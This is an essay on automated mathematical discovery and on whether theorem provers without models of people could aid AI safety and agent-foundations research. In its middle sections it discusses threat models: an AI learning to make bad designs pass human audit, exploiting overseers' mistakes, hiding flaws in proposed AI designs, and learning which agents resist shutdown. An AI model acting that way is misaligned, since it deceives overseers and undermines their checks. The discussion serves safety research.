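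From there AM found addition, multiplication and divisors. One of its rules was to look at extreme cases, so it examined numbers with very few divisors. The numbers with exactly three, such as 4, 9 and 25, are the squares of the numbers with exactly two, which are the primes. This pattern raised the primes' score. AM then conjectured that every number is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians had known the first for centuries, and Christian Goldbach had suggested the second in 1742.

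AM's results are weaker evidence than they appear that a machine can find good definitions without knowing anything about people. Lenat wrote the rules that decided what was interesting, watched the program run, named its concepts, and could direct its attention. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared his descriptions of AM with the rules printed in the thesis and found that they didn't always match. Some important steps seemed to depend on rules much more specialised than the general account suggested.

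Lenat and John Seely Brown gave another reason for caution in the same year. AM worked by making small changes to short programs in Lisp, a language so close to mathematics that a small change to a short definition often produces another meaningful definition, as with equality and length. As AM moved further from sets, its definitions got longer and most small changes produced nonsense. Its rules of thumb had been written for sets and were less useful for numbers, so it stopped producing interesting results. Much of its apparent judgment came from the language and the starting concepts, which people had designed.

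*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas et al., 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program can define new concepts from old ones, make conjectures and try to prove them. The program starts with a few basic notions from number theory or finite field theory. Its choices depend on a formula that scores how interesting each concept is. Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted to find a good formula automatically instead of writing it by hand, as Lenat had.

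A language model proposes many scoring formulas as short pieces of code. The researchers try each formula, keep the ones that lead to the best discoveries, and ask the model for variations on them. The resulting formulas did better than hand-written ones, but they were judged by whether they led the program to concepts that mathematicians already recognise. Human judgment therefore influenced the results twice, through the list of worthwhile concepts and through a language model trained on human writing. The method shows that a program can learn a rule for what mathematicians have found interesting, but not whether that rule would pick out good new concepts.

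Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues described in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), comes closest to a prover with no human examples to learn from. It starts with the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory, and a small language model that has not been trained on any text. The model proposes conjectures and guides the search for proofs. Grammar rules ensure that every conjecture is a meaningful statement, even at the beginning, when the model guesses at random.

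After each round, Minimo trains on its own results to propose conjectures that are difficult for its current prover but still provable. A failed search usually proves some other statements along the way, and Minimo learns from those as if they had been its goals. Over several rounds, the conjectures became harder and the prover stronger. The prover also improved on human-written theorems from a logic textbook and a teaching game about arithmetic, although it had never trained on them.

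A prover can get better without learning anything about people. Minimo still performs far below the provers that learned from human text, but it also uses a very small model, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the missing text and how much from size. Minimo was also given some important definitions. The axioms for groups, for example, are a definition that mathematicians took about fifty years to settle on in general form, from Évariste Galois in the 1830s to the 1880s.

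Unlike AM, Minimo doesn't define new concepts. It states its conjectures in the terms of the axioms and rates them by how hard they are to prove. Difficulty is useful for choosing practice problems, but it is a poor guide to which concepts are worth defining. For example, proving 300 + 400 = 700 from the axioms of arithmetic takes hundreds of steps, but the result is no more interesting than 3 + 4 = 7.

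## What a prover without a model of people could contribute

Minimo shows that a prover can improve without human text, though only on a small scale. Still, some safety researchers have long wanted capable AI systems that learn as little as possible about people.

### Why anyone would want one

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, imagine asking an AI to design a transit system for a new city. The planners like the design, but they then have to decide how strong their approval is as evidence that the design is good.

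In an invented example, 20 of every 100 possible designs are good, and planners would approve all 20, plus 8 of the bad ones by mistake. If the AI knows nothing about planners, a design they approve has a 20/28, or 71%, chance of being good. But an AI that can predict what planners approve may learn to make bad designs look good. If planners now approve 60 of the 80 bad designs, the chance falls to 20/80, or 25%. Kumar and Garrabrant say that a human model makes the audit less independent, much as a test reveals less about a student who has studied only past tests.

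Another worry is bugs. In 2019 OpenAI was training a language model to write text that people rated highly. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, and because the raters had given very low marks to sexually explicit text, the model learned to write nothing else. The staff were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The same error in a prover would probably train it to fail to prove things.

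Their third concern is manipulation, because an AI that can predict people's mistakes can also exploit them. By 2021 Garrabrant thought the best argument was about which differences overseers can detect. He guessed that after twenty years of work, people might be able to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about humans, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system that thinks about humans is helping or manipulating them.

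The argument about audits is weaker for provers than for city planners. If Lean checks a proof, it doesn't matter how persuasive the proof looks. The argument still applies fully to whatever people have to judge for themselves, such as an explanation of the proof or a suggested definition. Removing human models therefore makes the least difference to safety in the work a prover does best.

### What avoiding human models gives up

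Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, debated the idea with Garrabrant in 2021. Shah distinguished between grading an AI's results and grading its reasoning. Graders who assess the reasoning reveal a lot about themselves. Shah guessed that grading a physics system's reasoning would give it ten times as much information about people, though he said he had made up the number. Developers who want to avoid human models therefore have to grade mostly results and give up much of their control over how the system reasons.

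Shah thought a system without a model of people might be fairly safe if it were only somewhat smarter than people. He was much more afraid of a far smarter system, which might seek more resources, study the world to get them, and quickly learn about people in the process. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever, and both thought it would probably fail. Shah considered close human oversight more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant was pessimistic about every plan and wanted someone to explore this one because it was neglected.

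Shah's objection is less serious for a prover than for most systems, because a proof-checker grades results so well that developers have less need to grade the reasoning. The objection still applies, though, because developers can't tell from a valid proof what else the system was working out.

The strictest version of the proposal would rule out using the prover for agent foundations. A listener asked Garrabrant and Shah whether decision theory would be a safe subject for such a system. Garrabrant answered that thinking about agents in general is "already scary, but not as scary" as thinking about humans, and Shah thought the safest boundary would exclude thinking about agents in general too. A prover that works on Thornley's theorems, for instance, learns which kinds of agents resist shutdown and why.

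Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge two more difficulties. Nobody knows how to make a vague task exact without a model of people, so humans have to do that part. Even abstract puzzles also leak some information about whoever set them. A prover that receives fifty questions about off switches could infer that someone wants to be able to turn agents off.

### Testing a definition of goal-directedness

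Finding a definition can be divided into five steps: listing requirements, proposing a candidate, deriving its consequences, looking for counterexamples, and deciding whether to accept the candidate. Suppose a researcher called Maya wants a score for how goal-directed a system is, and has a prover with no model of people.

Maya starts with three requirements. The score shouldn't change if we double all the utilities. It should be zero for a system that acts at random, and for one that can't affect the goal. Maya has to supply this list because it expresses what she means by "goal-directed". For a concept like manipulation, she might also have to draw on people's categories or values. The prover can check whether the requirements contradict each other and whether one follows from the rest. It may therefore show at once that the requirements are too strong, but Maya won't notice a missing requirement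 until some score strikes her as absurd.

In a 2022 discussion of *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems*, one commenter argued that a proof assistant is no help to alignment because the hard part is producing definitions and statements of theorems. Another replied that people who have proved many theorems sometimes learn to write good ones, and that a machine might do the same. This commenter suggested that it could "babble about agent foundations" and researchers could look through the results for ideas.

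A prover could generate formulas that meet Maya's three requirements, but there are too many of them. If a score meets the requirements, so does its square, its cube, and so on. Programs that invent concepts have so far relied on human judgment to decide which ones are interesting, and this prover has none. Suggestions also carry more risk than proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue about a machine that may only prove theorems people have chosen in advance, with a checker that reports yes or no. The sceptical character concedes that this might be safe, but he objects when the other character wants the machine to propose designs for AI, because it could hide a flaw in a design that people might build.

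So Maya devises the candidate herself. She predicts each choice by giving every option a probability proportional to e^(expected utility), and the score is how much better these predictions are than random guessing. She then asks the prover whether the score meets her first requirement.

The formula fails because its score changes when the utilities are rescaled, as MacDermott and colleagues point out about a formula of this kind. Take a mouse that always goes to the cheese, with a utility of 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The formula predicts the mouse's choice with a probability of 88%, which gives a score of ln(0.88/0.5) = 0.57. Doubling the utilities raises the probability to 98% and the score to 0.67, even though the mouse behaves the same way. Maya repairs the formula by multiplying the utilities by an adjustable number, β, and choosing the value that predicts best. The mouse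 now scores 0.69 with either set of utilities, and the repaired formula is MacDermott and colleagues' measure. The prover can then prove that the new score meets all three requirements.

Mistakes at this stage are most likely to be in the question. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, recommends letting the verifier check the answer while the human checks the question. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes a system in which people's only job is to check the question. They hadn't finished checking when the paper came out, so it warned readers not to trust any of the proofs yet.

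Suppose Maya makes a mistake in writing "can't affect the goal" in Lean, so that no system meets the condition. Lean will then accept a one-line proof that every system that meets it scores zero, because there are none. She can catch the mistake by asking the prover for an example of a system that meets the condition. Working without Lean would be worse. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, warns economists that a language model will claim to prove a false theorem as readily as a true one. But Lean isn't a complete safeguard. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that formal code can be sloppy too.

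Provers can be very good at finding counterexamples. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. That conjecture had already been stated, but Maya has to tell the prover what would count against her definition.

She might add that two nearly identical systems should get similar scores. Imagine two robots that follow the same rules except for their first move. The rules are to wander at random in the left room and to head for a charger in the right room. The first robot turns left and scores close to 0. The second turns right, makes 100 correct choices between two directions, and scores about 69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has this weakness, because it scores only the situations a system actually gets into.

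The prover could calculate that a thermostat can outscore a perfect chess program, but it would not flag this as a result that might bother people. Maya can partly make up for this by listing twenty pairs of systems that she is sure how to rank and asking the prover to check each pair. If the prover reports a false counterexample, redoing the calculation will easily expose the error. If it finds no counterexample, one could still exist unless the prover also proves that none does.

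The prover can show that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, but only Maya can decide whether that is acceptable. A wrong decision may go unnoticed until someone uses the definition. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score can be misleadingly low if a system pursues something that nobody thought to measure. An engineer might then release a dangerous system because of a good score that was calculated correctly but measured the wrong thing.

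### A conjecture that AI proved for the field

A similar division of labour has already worked in agent foundations. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof about natural latents, variables meant to explain why different minds share concepts. They had two versions of the definition. The strict version requires that you can work out the variable almost exactly from either of two records. The loose version requires only that a second record tells you almost nothing new about the variable once you have the first.

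A coin's exact bias can fit the loose version but not the strict one, because a few hundred tosses don't reveal its later decimal places. The rounded bias may fit both. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that something like rounding always works: whenever a variable meets the loose conditions with a small error, another variable meets the strict ones with an error at most some fixed number of times as large.

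That August they thought they had proved it, with 9 as the fixed number. About six weeks later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that one of the published steps was wrong, as Lorell explains in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. In 2026, after about a month of trying, Lorell got language models to write a proof in Lean, with 1,771 as the number. Other researchers and their models then lowered the number to below 7 and showed that it has to be more than 2.

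These models had read a great deal about people, but the conjecture concerns only probabilities, so an equally strong prover without a model of people could presumably have proved it too. People checked whether the conjecture had been stated correctly. Another researcher had already written it in Lean independently, without AI, and he used Lorell's proof to prove his own version. If either of them had misstated the conjecture, the proof would probably not have carried over so easily.

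The prover also helped when a conjecture was false. One participant wanted a stronger theorem, in which the strict variable would make the two records at least as close to independent as the loose one does. Claude found a counterexample with two related coins and explained why it works. A random variable can reveal the first coin's result only 1% of the time, while a fixed rule that reveals anything useful incurs the full penalty. The strict variable is then 100 times worse on the other conditions, and this factor can be arbitrarily large. Claude added that the problem disappears if we allow a little slack, and the participant began looking at a weaker version. Claude's explanation was more useful than the bare exceptions Abel gave his readers, because it showed what to change.

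### How much time free proofs would save

The last example took a year to get from an exact statement to a proof, longer than some in the field would have expected. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the sceptic says that MIRI had almost never gone more than about a week knowing exactly which theorem it wanted. He thinks a machine that proved theorems on demand would have put the field "maybe a week or a month ahead". But Garrabrant spent seven months looking for an algorithm that passed the Benford test, so the estimate looks too low even for MIRI's own work.

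In a hypothetical project where finding definitions takes 70% of the time and proving theorems takes the other 30%, even a prover that could settle famous conjectures would make the work at most 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. It would reach that limit only if it proved every theorem instantly.

Suppose that a researcher takes two weeks to devise each candidate definition and four weeks to refute it by proving something unacceptable from it. Ten candidates would take 60 weeks. If the proofs took no time, the same ten candidates would take 20 weeks, a third as long.

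Both descriptions can fit the same project. Say it lasts 100 weeks, with 10 spent on requirements, 60 on the ten candidates, and 30 on the main theorems about the definition that survives. The researcher would say the definition took 70% of the time, but 40 of those 70 weeks went into proofs. A prover would save those 40 weeks and the final 30, so the project would take 30 weeks, a speedup of 3.3 times. In the terms used earlier, p is 0.3 and s is 70/30, or 2.3, so s/(1 − p) is 3.3.

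Definitions are still the hard step in this project, since devising them and their requirements is all that remains. Proofs can therefore help substantially even when definitions are the bottleneck. After Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did well on olympiad problems in 2024, one supporter of the field similarly called proofs "a critical arc in the loop", even though much of the work is searching for the right formalisations.

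The saving of 40 weeks is a best case. If Maya needs a week per candidate to write the exact questions and check the Lean versions, ten candidates take 30 weeks, not 20. Part of that extra time comes from using a prover without a model of people, since a prover with one could do some of this work by inferring what she meant. She could have a separate language model translate her questions, but she would then have to watch for mistakes or manipulation in the translation.

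Proofs are also still hard to get. *FrontierMath Erdős* gave AI systems a budget of $300 for each of 68 open problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved about two of them (3%). Thomas Bloom had picked those problems partly for their difficulty, and refuting a new definition is usually much easier. Still, if the prover could refute only half of Maya's ten candidates, the work would take 40 weeks, not counting the time for checking.

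The largest uncertainty is how people spend the four weeks. The prover would save nearly all the time they spend on proofs, but almost none of the time they spend on questions such as whether it matters that a thermostat outscores a chess program. Researchers working on logical induction and natural latents spent a fair amount of their time on exact questions. In work on low impact and manipulation, most of the objections were stories about paint, photograph albums and charities, and each took only a few sentences to state once somebody had thought of it.

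### Concepts that are easy to prove things about

Proofs that are easy to produce could also lead the field in the wrong direction. After Lorell published his result, the number fell from 1,771 to 698, 517, 96 and then below 7, and someone opened a prediction market on how low it would go. There were good reasons to lower it. One participant expected a proof close to the true value to reveal more about why the theorem holds. But another, who had used a lot of compute on the problem, admitted that he didn't think it particularly important for the wider theory of natural abstractions and had enjoyed it because it was a tricky formal problem.

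A definition can attract this kind of work because it suits a prover. Suppose Maya can choose between a theory of agents that always choose perfectly and a theory of agents with limited time to think. If the prover returns a hundred theorems about the first and none about the second, the first will look more successful, or in Carnap's terms more fruitful, even though people care more about the second because every real agent is limited.

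Researchers already have this bias without AI, since they prefer subjects where they can finish a proof. A prover could even reduce it. Lorell's proof was so ugly that he declined to write it out in prose, and few people would have produced it by hand. A prover that handles messy concepts as well as tidy ones would give researchers less reason to choose the tidy ones, but one that succeeds only with tidy concepts would make the bias worse.

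Which of these happens depends partly on what researchers count as progress. Before she submits a question, Maya could write down what she would do after each possible answer. If she would keep the same definition whatever the prover returned, the theorem might still be worth having, but it wouldn't help her decide what a goal is.
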